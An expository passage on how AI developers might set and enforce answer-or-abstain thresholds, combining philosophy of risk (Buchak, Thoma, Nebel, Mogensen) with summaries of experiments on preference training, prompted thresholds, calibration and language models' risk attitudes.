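Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it's equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle.

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief | Intense pain |
| Ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for himself. But if we don't know his attitude to risk, she thinks we should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In general, she thinks we should use the person's own attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

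Her argument depends on how we could justify the choice to him afterwards. If heat causes intense pain, it would sound irresponsible to tell him that it might have been a spasm. If ice leaves him in moderate pain, we can say that heat might have been much worse. Bad results need a stronger justification than good ones. But every missed benefit needs some justification, so she doesn't recommend looking only at the worst case. If he wanted to take the risk, that justifies the choice however it turns out.

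Majorities have less authority on this view. Buchak thinks that when we buy ice cream for a stranger, learning that most people prefer chocolate could sway us, but learning that most people would take a risk should not if we know that a sizeable minority wouldn't. So if Ana, Ben and Chloe's thresholds differ only because they value errors differently, a developer could use the median. If they differ in caution, the developer would need a stricter threshold than the median, even though the three numbers are the same in both cases.

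Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes a rough limit from Buchak's later work that gives a sense of how strict it would be. By that limit, caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the edge of what is reasonable. This means r(0.5) = 1/6. It doesn't determine the rest of the function, but if r is a power of p, the power is about 2.6.

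| Cost of an error (L), apart from caution | Threshold if neutral | Threshold if r(p) = p² | Threshold near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The cautious default would withhold the 70% answer about the cough medicine even if users considered a wrong answer only as bad as a right answer is good. Thoma notes that the philosopher Orri Stefánsson has extended the principle to ambiguity aversion. A developer who accepted this extension would also give the worst case a high weight α when the odds are vague.

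### Does a person's caution bind others?

One argument for deferring to people's own attitudes to risk is that these attitudes help determine which gambles are in their interest. Another is that respecting their autonomy means choosing as they would. Thoma argues that the strength of both arguments depends on what an attitude to risk is.

Suppose a cautious patient gets the risky treatment and loses no years of life. If she minds exposure to danger in itself, the choice deprived her of something she valued, but if she is cautious only as a way of pursuing a long life, she got everything she wanted. Buchak's theory treats attitudes to risk as a means of pursuing other ends, as in the second case. Thoma concludes that the argument from interests then seems to fail, which makes deference harder to defend within Buchak's theory.

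Respecting someone's autonomy might still require deferring to how they choose, but not to every habit. Thoma gives the example of someone who always takes the left of two identical heads of lettuce. Handing this person the one on the right wouldn't be disrespectful. Caution may be more central to a person's character than a habit like this. But even a cautious person might want someone bolder to act for them, so a survey should ask people what threshold they want the system to use, as well as how they choose for themselves.

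Thoma also suggests that deference may matter more when one person stands in for another, especially under that person's instructions, than when an official sets a policy. By that reasoning, the system has more reason to follow a threshold that Chloe states for her own questions than to follow her answer to a survey about everyone's default.

The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks we are allowed to be more careful with other people than they would be themselves, because we feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma replies that someone who avoids a risk to spare their own feelings is no longer choosing purely for the other person. If feeling responsible instead means that the decision-maker may choose how cautious to be, it's unclear why they may be more cautious than the other person but not bolder.

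### Two ways to respect a group

A developer who wants to defer to many people at once can evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own attitude to risk, then add up the results. Alternatively, the developer can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome, then evaluate the totals using an attitude to risk.

Mogensen gives a case where the methods give different answers. Two people, here called Jan and Kira, both have r(p) = p². Either each gets a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss gives one of them 11 and the other 0.

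| | Certain option | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own valuation | 5 | 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 |
| Sum of their valuations | 10 | 5.5 |
| Total welfare, however the coin lands | 10 | 11 |

Adding up each person's own valuation favours the certain option. Comparing totals favours the toss, because the total is certain to be 11 and so caution makes no difference. The doctor and the lawyer faced the same conflict, but their odds were unknown.

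Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes supports the certain option, which both Jan and Kira want. But someone who judges choices only by total welfare can't accept it. Measuring the value of outcomes in some other way doesn't remove the problem, as he shows with an example based on Jacob Nebel's work. A lottery has 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Jan $1m, Kira $0 | Jan $1m, Kira $0 |
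| 90–99 | Jan $5m, Kira $1m | Jan $1m, Kira $5m |
| 100 | Jan $0, Kira $1m | Jan $1m, Kira $0 |

Whichever ticket comes up, both lotteries give the same two prizes, though sometimes to different people. If it doesn't matter who gets which prize, the two outcomes are always equally good. But if each person's utility is the square root of their winnings in millions, both people prefer Lottery 2. Jan values it at 1, against about 0.99 for Lottery 1, and Kira values it at 0.022, against 0.012. Following their shared preference means caring about something besides how good the outcome is.

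The gap can be much larger for an AI system. Suppose a million people each ask one question, and each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and no answer 0.5, and everyone has r(p) = p². Each person values an answer at 0.49, so a system that follows their valuations should abstain. But answering would produce a total very close to 700,000, compared with 500,000 for abstaining, so a developer who looks at totals would have it answer. Judging a system by its overall error rate also relies on totals, and so ignores how much each person minds the risk of being one of the about 300,000 who get a wrong answer. The total becomes risky again if one mistake could affect all the users at once.

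The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging people's risk functions, with extra weight for the more cautious, and applying the result to total welfare. This can't protect Jan and Kira from the coin toss, because the total involves no risk. Pettigrew accepts this consequence because the toss is certain to produce more welfare. Mogensen objects only that nobody can defend such a choice as respecting Jan and Kira's attitudes.

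### From a stranger to a society

Buchak also uses her principle to work out how a society should distribute benefits. She imagines people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows who they are and each has an equal chance of being anyone. Being badly off is then like getting the bad outcome of a gamble. If they follow the cautious default, they would give extra weight to those who are worse off, but some weight to everyone.

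This is called rank-weighted utilitarianism, because a person's weight depends on their rank. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows what can go wrong when the results of a policy are uncertain. In his example, the results for two people, again called Jan and Kira here, depend on a fair coin. The worse-off person gets a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4. Each person also gives a weight of 3/4 to their own worse outcome and 1/4 to their better one.

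| Policy | Heads: Jan, Kira | Tails: Jan, Kira | Jan's valuation | Kira's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20, 20 | 50, 10 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Q | 20, 15 | 60, 20 | 30 | 16.25 |
| R | 10, 20 | 50, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| S | 46, 10 | 10, 46 | 19 | 19 |

A planner might score each outcome first and then apply the same caution to the scores. P scores 20 on both heads and tails. Q scores 16.25 on heads and 30 on tails, which is worth about 19.7 after adjusting for caution. The planner therefore chooses P, although both people prefer Q.

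The planner could instead combine Jan's and Kira's own valuations, giving more weight to the lower one. R then scores 20 and Q about 19.7, so the planner chooses R. But Q gives a better distribution whichever way the coin lands. On heads, for example, Q gives the two people 20 and 15, while R gives them 20 and 10.

Nebel argues that someone behind the veil would treat being Jan or Kira, after heads or tails, as four equally likely outcomes of one gamble, rather than use either method. With weights of the same kind, S is worth 19 and both P and R are worth 17.5. The person behind the veil would therefore choose S over R, even though both people prefer R, and over P, even though P has the better distribution on heads and on tails by the rule's own scores.

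Nebel thinks this casts doubt on Buchak's argument from the veil, but doesn't claim to refute her theory of individual choice. The objection doesn't apply to her advice about the injured shoulder, since that choice affects only one person. But it does mean a developer can't extend that advice to a population just by giving more weight to whoever would do worst.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to the assumption that people have an equal chance of being anyone. To use it, they would have to know how many people would end up in each social position under each principle of justice. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this, since it depends on wages, technology, people's tastes and much else. Even if they could, principles chosen in light of these facts couldn't be used to criticize them.

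Weithman limits this objection to principles for a society's basic institutions. He allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. Where to set a system's answer threshold is also a narrow question, and a developer can estimate how many users hold each attitude. Nebel's objection is therefore the more serious one for AI developers.

### How people choose for others

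People don't seem to follow any of these rules consistently. Thoma cites Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu's review of experiments, which found that people's choices for others had little to do with what they predicted the others would choose. Whether people were more cautious or bolder for others than for themselves varied by setting.

Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, suspected that the usual method was partly responsible. It asks people to choose between a sure amount and a gamble for a stranger. The choice doesn't affect their own money, so a selfish person has no reason to think about it. The researchers compared this with a method that made people weigh the stranger's prize against money for themselves.

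The researchers first found the sure amount that each participant considered as good as a gamble. The median participant was indifferent between $9 and a 50% chance of $18.50. The researchers then increased both amounts by half. They asked participants how much money for themselves would be as good as a stranger receiving $13.50 for certain, and how much would be as good as the stranger receiving a 50% chance of $27.75. Someone who answered $6 for the sure amount and $4 for the gamble would count as more cautious for the stranger than for themselves.

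The analysis covers 267 American adults. The results for the costly method exclude the 54 adults it identified as selfish in choices about risk.

| Chance of winning | Method | More cautious for others | Equally cautious | More cautious for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Costly | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| 50% | Costless | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| 80% | Costly | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 80% | Costless | 36% | 8% | 56% |

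The two methods give opposite results, and those from the costless method hardly change when the selfish participants are left out. Agranov and colleagues trust the costly method more because its results were more consistent and better predicted answers to a question they had held back.

But the costly method may measure something besides caution. The paper mentions an earlier experiment by Christine Exley, in which people used risk as an excuse to give less to charity. Participants here could likewise have undervalued a stranger's gamble as an excuse to keep their money. They would then look cautious on the stranger's behalf only when giving cost them money, which fits both sets of results.

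In one experiment, how cautious people were when choosing for themselves didn't predict how cautious they were when choosing for a stranger. So if developers may use any reasonable attitude to uncertainty, we have little reason to expect them to use their own. The experiment doesn't show whether the strangers would have welcomed the extra caution.

### When declining is the riskier choice

Ice was the cautious choice because its worst result was milder than heat's. When an AI system declines to answer, the worst result isn't always milder than if it had answered. Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the system thinks there is a 5% chance that it's serious. If the system gives no advice, the person will stay at home. The utilities in this example are invented.

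| | Serious (5%) | Harmless (95%) | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise going to hospital | 80 | 95 | 94.25 | 93.5 |
| Give no advice | 0 | 100 | 95 | 90.25 |

A cautious person would want a warning that is 95% likely to be unnecessary, while a neutral person would narrowly prefer no advice. If a developer made the system "cautious" by requiring more confidence before it says anything, the system would withhold the warning.

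The threshold formula misses this problem because it gives abstention a fixed value. Suppose a person who gets no answer has a 70% chance of finding it elsewhere, and otherwise comes to as much harm as a wrong answer would cause. Abstention is then a gamble, which a person with r(p) = p² values at 0.7² = 0.49. They prefer an answer that is 80% likely to be right, which they value at 0.8² = 0.64. A developer who counts abstention as a certain 0.70 would wrongly conclude that they prefer abstention.

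Applying the cautious default to one question at a time can also make a system stricter than a cautious person would want. Take a user with r(p) = p² who values no answer at 0.5. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth 0.49, so they would rather not have it. Now suppose they ask two such questions, with independent errors. The chance of at least one right answer is 91%, and the chance of two is 49%, so having both answers is worth

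0.91² + 0.49² ≈ 1.07,

compared with 1 for no answers. Over a hundred such questions, the answers are worth about 67 and abstaining is worth 50. Mogensen stresses that this theory has to be applied to final outcomes, because evaluating the parts of a gamble separately can give conflicting results. Adding up is easier to defend here than it was for a million users, because the person who suffers from the wrong answers also benefits from the right ones.

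Philosophers also disagree about taking risks for people who are already badly off. According to Thoma, Lisa Hecht argues that taking a risk for someone can be permissible if it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life, while Julian Jonker thinks that vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when we don't know the person's attitude to risk. For someone who can't afford a doctor, an answer that is 70% likely to be right may be the best help available. Before adopting a cautious default, a developer would need to know what such people do when they get "I don't know" as an answer.

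## Whether a model can be made to follow the target

A developer who has chosen a threshold still has to get the system to apply it. A trained language model already has some level of caution, which depends partly on how the developer combined raters' judgements.

### The target that training sets by default

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer gives each answer a score s, chosen so that the scores predict the raters' choices, and then trains the model to give answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

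probability that a rater prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_x − s_y))).

The formula gives each answer one score, as if all raters had the same taste and differed only by chance. When their tastes differ, fitting the scores combines those tastes by a rule that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that this rule can be the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, added up over the alternatives.

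Suppose raters judge three replies to the question about the cough medicine: a confident yes, a hedged yes and "I don't know". Fifty-five percent rank them in that order. The other 45% put the hedged reply first, "I don't know" second and the confident reply last.

| Reply | Share who prefer it to the confident reply | Share who prefer it to the hedged reply | Share who prefer it to "I don't know" | Borda score |
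|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| Hedged | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| "I don't know" | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

The hedged reply wins, although a majority prefers the confident reply to either alternative. The median rule would have chosen the confident reply, because both groups' preferences have a single peak.

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A reply's predicted wins rise with its score, so the reply with the most wins gets the highest score. The fitted scores here are about 1.52 for the hedged reply, 0.99 for the confident one and 0 for "I don't know". These scores imply that only 37% of raters prefer the confident reply to the hedged one, but the true share is 55%.

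The outcome is defensible, because nobody ranks the hedged reply last and 45% rank the confident one last. But it depends on choices unrelated to the raters' tastes. If the developer leaves out "I don't know", which no rater ranks first, the confident reply wins 55% to 45%. It also wins if the developer keeps all three replies but has raters compare the confident and hedged ones more than 4.5 times as often as either of the other pairs.

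Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% claimed to prefer "I don't know" to the hedged reply, the hedged reply's score would fall to 0.90 and the confident reply would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution would show the developer that raters disagree about the confident reply, but the developer would still need a rule for choosing. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a model whose answers tend to be preferred to those of any competing model. In this example, that model would give the confident reply. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the usual way of fitting them can even violate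 the Pareto principle.

Preference training may also make a model's confidence less accurate, so that a threshold on that confidence works less well. Moon compared versions of four open models from before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

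A developer could state the target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. They suggest telling the model the threshold t and that abstaining scores t. According to Moon, the four frontier models in their case study abstained more often as t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a system that always abstains.

Moon tested whether smaller models follow such a rule, using 1,000 short factual questions. The main tests covered 12 versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, with each model saved after each of three training stages. Some prompts contained only the rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on a subset of 500 questions.

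| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Rule and added line, t = 0.5 | Rule and added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

The added line changed the models' behaviour far more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, it raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Even with no rule, it raised abstention from 4% to 54%. With the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less often when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, though the higher threshold should have made them more cautious.

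Other wording changes also had large effects. At the same threshold of 0.75, average abstention was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. A tester who saw only the 91% result might think the models were obeying a strict threshold, when they were mostly responding to being offered the option to abstain.

Some of the models' decisions fit no consistent policy. If a model declines a question when told to answer only if it is at least 75% sure, but answers it when the threshold is 90%, no single estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions. Across five thresholds, Moon found reversals like this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst of the 12 versions. Random variation may explain some of them, and stating a threshold could itself change a model's estimate.

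With the added line, reversals were much rarer. At t = 0.5, OLMo 3 7B Instruct declined 483 of 500 questions, but it got 32% of those right when told never to abstain. Declining so many would comply with the rule if the model's estimates were almost all below 50%, but those estimates would be poor.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate anything. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and gave the threshold. A model that followed the rule would give an answer with a 70% chance of being right at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The scale gives low scores to models that shift gradually between withholding and answering, but even a model that shifted fairly gradually around the correct thresholds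 would score about 0.22. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also relied partly on their own estimates, so for them the test doesn't fully isolate the use of the threshold.

Two larger models did better on this test, Qwen3-14B with 0.46 and Phi-4 with 0.31. But when they were given real questions with the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that handles stated odds well will also apply a threshold to its own uncertainty.

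### Confidence affects abstention without fixing the threshold

Models can fail in these ways and still abstain systematically. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that confidence strongly predicted abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671B DeepSeek model and an 80B Qwen model. The researchers first gave each model 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain and recorded its confidence. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as alternative explanations did.

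The researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by changing confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity on 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and on 25 it had answered with low confidence. Adding this difference to the activity on other questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often.

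A model can use its confidence and still apply the wrong threshold. The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated level, and the models abstained more when that level was higher. But Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the level was 10%. If one of the four options is correct, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question.

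The stated level may have had more effect here than in Moon's study because these models were mostly much larger, the questions had fixed options, and the prompt told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then compare it with the stated level. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results come from models that already abstained more often.

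A model's reported confidence affected whether it abstained, separately from the probabilities it gave to the options, even though the reports were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Correcting only the probabilities might therefore not make a model abstain at the right point.

### Enforcing the threshold from outside

A developer can have ordinary software apply the threshold instead of relying on the model's decision. In Moon's version, the model always gives its best answer, and a second prompt asks it whether that answer is correct. The developer then uses questions with known answers to convert the model's replies into realistic probabilities. The software releases an answer only if its probability of being correct is above t, so raising t can never increase the number of answers released.

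The table compares this method with the prompt that offered "I abstain", averaged over the 12 versions. The scores are relative to the score of a system that always abstains, on the scale where a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns t.

| Threshold | Answered, prompt | Answered, software | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, software | Score, prompt | Score, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
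| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

The software was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it released more answers. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. These results also relied on known answers to the test questions, though no question's own answer was used to set its probability.

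When Moon calibrated the software on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and used it on those in PopQA, the software released 29% of answers at t = 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the prompt at t = 0.5. An external threshold follows the target only as well as its probabilities fit the questions users ask.

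Training the model to apply the threshold had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B Instruct on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a lower threshold that wasn't in its training and at which it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.4 and 0.6, neither of which was in its training, this version did better than it would have by always abstaining, but at 0.75 it did not.

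Both trained versions were fragile. At 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions they answered to about 93%, so a user who only wanted a short reply would have removed most of the caution.

The failure at 0.75 may be specific to OLMo 3 or to this training method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on two thresholds in a single run, did better than always abstaining at 0.75. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi, Wang and Li in which a single model responded weakly to stated penalties, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Training a model for one penalty might suit a developer with one fixed target, but changing the target would mean retraining.

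Moon's experiments tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions. The results varied even within this range. When given only the rule, OLMo 2 32B scored well above always abstaining at 0.75, but none of the 12 smaller versions did.

### The attitudes models already show

A model can also have attitudes to risk and ambiguity that nobody set. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) adapted Ellsberg's urn experiment for language models. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time. Olmo3-7B Instruct was an apparent exception, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

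Tak and colleagues call this far stronger ambiguity aversion than is typical of people, but the test measures how often a model avoids unknown odds, not how much it would give up to avoid them. Suppose the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0% to 100%. Under the Hurwicz rule, a bet on red from that urn is worth 1 − α, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. A model with an α of 0.51 would therefore choose the known urn every time, just like one with an α of 1. Measuring α would require varying the odds in the known urn, as the Dutch surveys did with their lotteries. Since only red paid, a model that treated red as the less likely colour in the unknown urn would also look ambiguity-averse.

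When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it was close to risk-neutral in choices with known odds. It took a gamble when the average payoff was above the sure amount and refused it when the average was below. A developer who checked only choices with known odds could conclude that the model was neutral about uncertainty in general and miss its preference for known odds.

Prompts could change these attitudes, but not precisely. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost stopped gambling, and milder wording didn't reliably soften the effect. Changing the model's internal activity produced more gradual but less reliable shifts. Telling a system to "be cautious" could therefore make it much more cautious than users want.

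GPT-4o looked more risk-averse than the people it was asked to imitate in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used lottery choices from surveys in four cities. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, both OpenAI models, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose as that person would. They then estimated r in the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality and higher values mean more risk aversion.

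| Survey | Number of respondents | People's r | GPT-4o's r | o1-mini's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the respondents in all four surveys, and o1-mini was in every city except Hong Kong. The differences are large. For example, one of the Sydney gambles offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5. Someone with the respondents' average r would value it the same as a certain 7.3, while someone with GPT-4o's r would value it the same as a certain 1.7.

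Changing the prompt from English to Chinese also raised GPT-4o's r for Nanjing from 0.357 to 0.951, further from the respondents' 0.130. The models missed much of the variety between cities. The simulated attitudes had a similar bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the respondents' distributions varied in shape and sometimes nearly had two peaks. The simulation would therefore hide divisions in a population even before anyone averaged the attitudes.

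Because the models were playing assigned roles, these numbers don't show how GPT-4o or o1-mini would choose without a role. Together with the Qwen3-4B results, they suggest that developers should measure the attitudes of the particular model they use, in the language and setting where people will use it.

### Models as stand-ins for a population

Instead of running an expensive survey, a developer might hope to have a model predict how different groups would answer, using prompts such as "How would a 60-year-old woman answer?" *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested such prompts on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, with every combination of the available demographic facts. The models predicted how particular people had judged the toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness or emotion of a text.

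Prompts that included every demographic fact never gave the best agreement with people's judgements. For toxicity, Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 0.276 with no facts to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic facts. Adding race alone reduced Llama-3.2-3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

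Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement is highest with one to three facts, but DeepSeek-R1-7B did best on sentiment with five, and Llama-3.2-3B improved on emotion only with four or five. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards shorter prompts. With eight facts available, there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to include all eight, so the best of the 56 is more likely to look good by chance. However, the full toxicity prompt did significantly worse for most models, which chance alone doesn't explain.

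The facts that best predicted differences between people's judgements didn't reliably improve a model's predictions either. One reason may be that members of a group react to words differently. In the sentiment data, for example, words that pointed to a given label for women often pointed away from it for men.

None of these tasks measured attitudes to risk or ambiguity. Those attitudes would probably be harder to reproduce with demographic prompts, because demographics explain so little of the variation in them.

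Some models also exaggerate group differences when asked about risk directly. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two models 400 invented personas and asked whether each person was risk-loving, neutral or risk-averse. Llama3-8B-Instruct labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the figures were 90% and 16%. The researchers note that earlier studies of people also found women to be more risk-averse, but a gap this wide looks more like a stereotype.

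When the same models had to choose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of the personas, the difference between men and women disappeared. A developer could therefore get a strong gender effect or none, depending on how they asked.

### Training a model on a persona's attitude

Liu and colleagues then tried to train the models to match each persona's attitude. They labelled every persona with the risk category from their first test, and paired a statement that fitted the label with one that didn't. For an adventurous persona, the preferred statement might be "Risk adds excitement" and the rejected one might be about safe investments. Training made the model more likely to produce the preferred statement and less likely to produce the rejected one.

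To check the result, the researchers used new personas with clearly described attitudes and fitted a model of choice in which a higher λ means that losses count more heavily.

| Persona's attitude to risk | Llama3-8B-Instruct, λ before | λ after | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk for gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Seeks risk for gains, avoids it for losses | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
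| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Avoids risk for gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Every λ moved in the intended direction, and the models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. But the resulting values were not always realistic. For the personas who avoid all risk, the fitted values for the trained Llama model imply that a $100 loss counts only about 37% as much as a $100 gain. Real people who avoid risk would normally give the loss at least as much weight as the gain. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct started from more plausible values but hardly changed.

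The training labels are another weakness, because a model produced them by classifying invented people. A model trained on them could learn to apply its stereotypes more consistently, and checking it against the described attitudes of other invented people wouldn't reveal the problem. For a better test, researchers could train a model on some of a real person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. The Dutch panel's repeated bets would suit this test, if researchers allowed for how often people contradict themselves.

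## One setting, several settings or none

Combining people's attitudes is much easier if a system doesn't need the same answer threshold for everyone. Whether a developer should give up having one threshold depends on how much worse off a single setting leaves users.

### The cost of one setting

Suppose a system's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is 20% sure of an answer as often as it is 80% sure. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and no answer t, a user gains p − t from an answer with probability p of being right. If the developer sets the system's threshold at τ, and τ is above t, the user misses every answer with confidence between the two. The average loss per question is the integral of p − t from t to τ, which is

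(τ − t)²/2.

If τ is below t, the user gets unwanted answers instead, and the formula is the same. The single setting with the lowest average loss is therefore the mean of the users' thresholds, and that loss is half the variance of those thresholds.

Ana, Ben and Chloe have thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. A single setting at the mean, 0.717, gives an average loss of 0.0136 per question, and the median, 0.75, gives a slightly higher loss of 0.0142. With two settings, 0.50 for Ana and 0.825 for Ben and Chloe, the loss falls to 0.0019. The table shows how much each user gains per question compared with a system that never answers.

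| User | With their own threshold | With one setting (0.717) | With two settings (0.50 and 0.825) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| Ben | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Chloe | 0.005 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.052 |

The single setting loses about a quarter of the possible benefit, and Chloe would be better off without the system. The second setting recovers 86% of that loss, though Ben does slightly worse than before.

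These figures depend on which questions people ask. If the system's confidence were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the losses would double. If it were nearly always below 0.4 or above 0.95, the choice of setting would hardly matter. The figures also assume that the gap between a right and a wrong answer is the same size for every user, and other scales would weight the users differently.

A developer with several settings still has to decide which one each person gets. Suppose they assign settings by a demographic trait that explains 3% of the variance in thresholds. Giving each group its own average threshold removes only the variance between groups, so it reduces the loss by only 3%, from 0.0136 to 0.0132. The 3% is illustrative because it comes from the 30-country experiment, which measured ambiguity premiums rather than answer thresholds.

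Asking users directly could recover more, but only if the developer allows for noise. In the Dutch panel, two measurements of the same person's ambiguity aversion correlated at only about 0.25. If measured thresholds were equally noisy and true thresholds didn't change, three-quarters of their measured variance would be error. Giving users exactly the thresholds they reported would produce three times the loss of a single setting. Moving each reported threshold three-quarters of the way towards the average would produce a quarter less loss than a single setting. Unadjusted personal settings beat a single setting only when the correlation is above 0.5.

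### Reporting a probability instead

The developer could also have the system report its confidence and let users decide whether to use each answer. Ana would use an answer at 70% and Chloe would ignore it. If the system reported the true probabilities and users applied their thresholds correctly, nobody would lose anything. No system knows the true probability for every question, so computer scientists have studied how good the reported probabilities must be to serve people who are affected differently by errors.

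The usual way to train a predictor is to fix a penalty for each kind of error and minimize the total. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of the problem with this. The same prediction about an infectious disease might determine whether someone can go for a stroll or work in a nursing home, and a missed infection matters far more in the nursing home.

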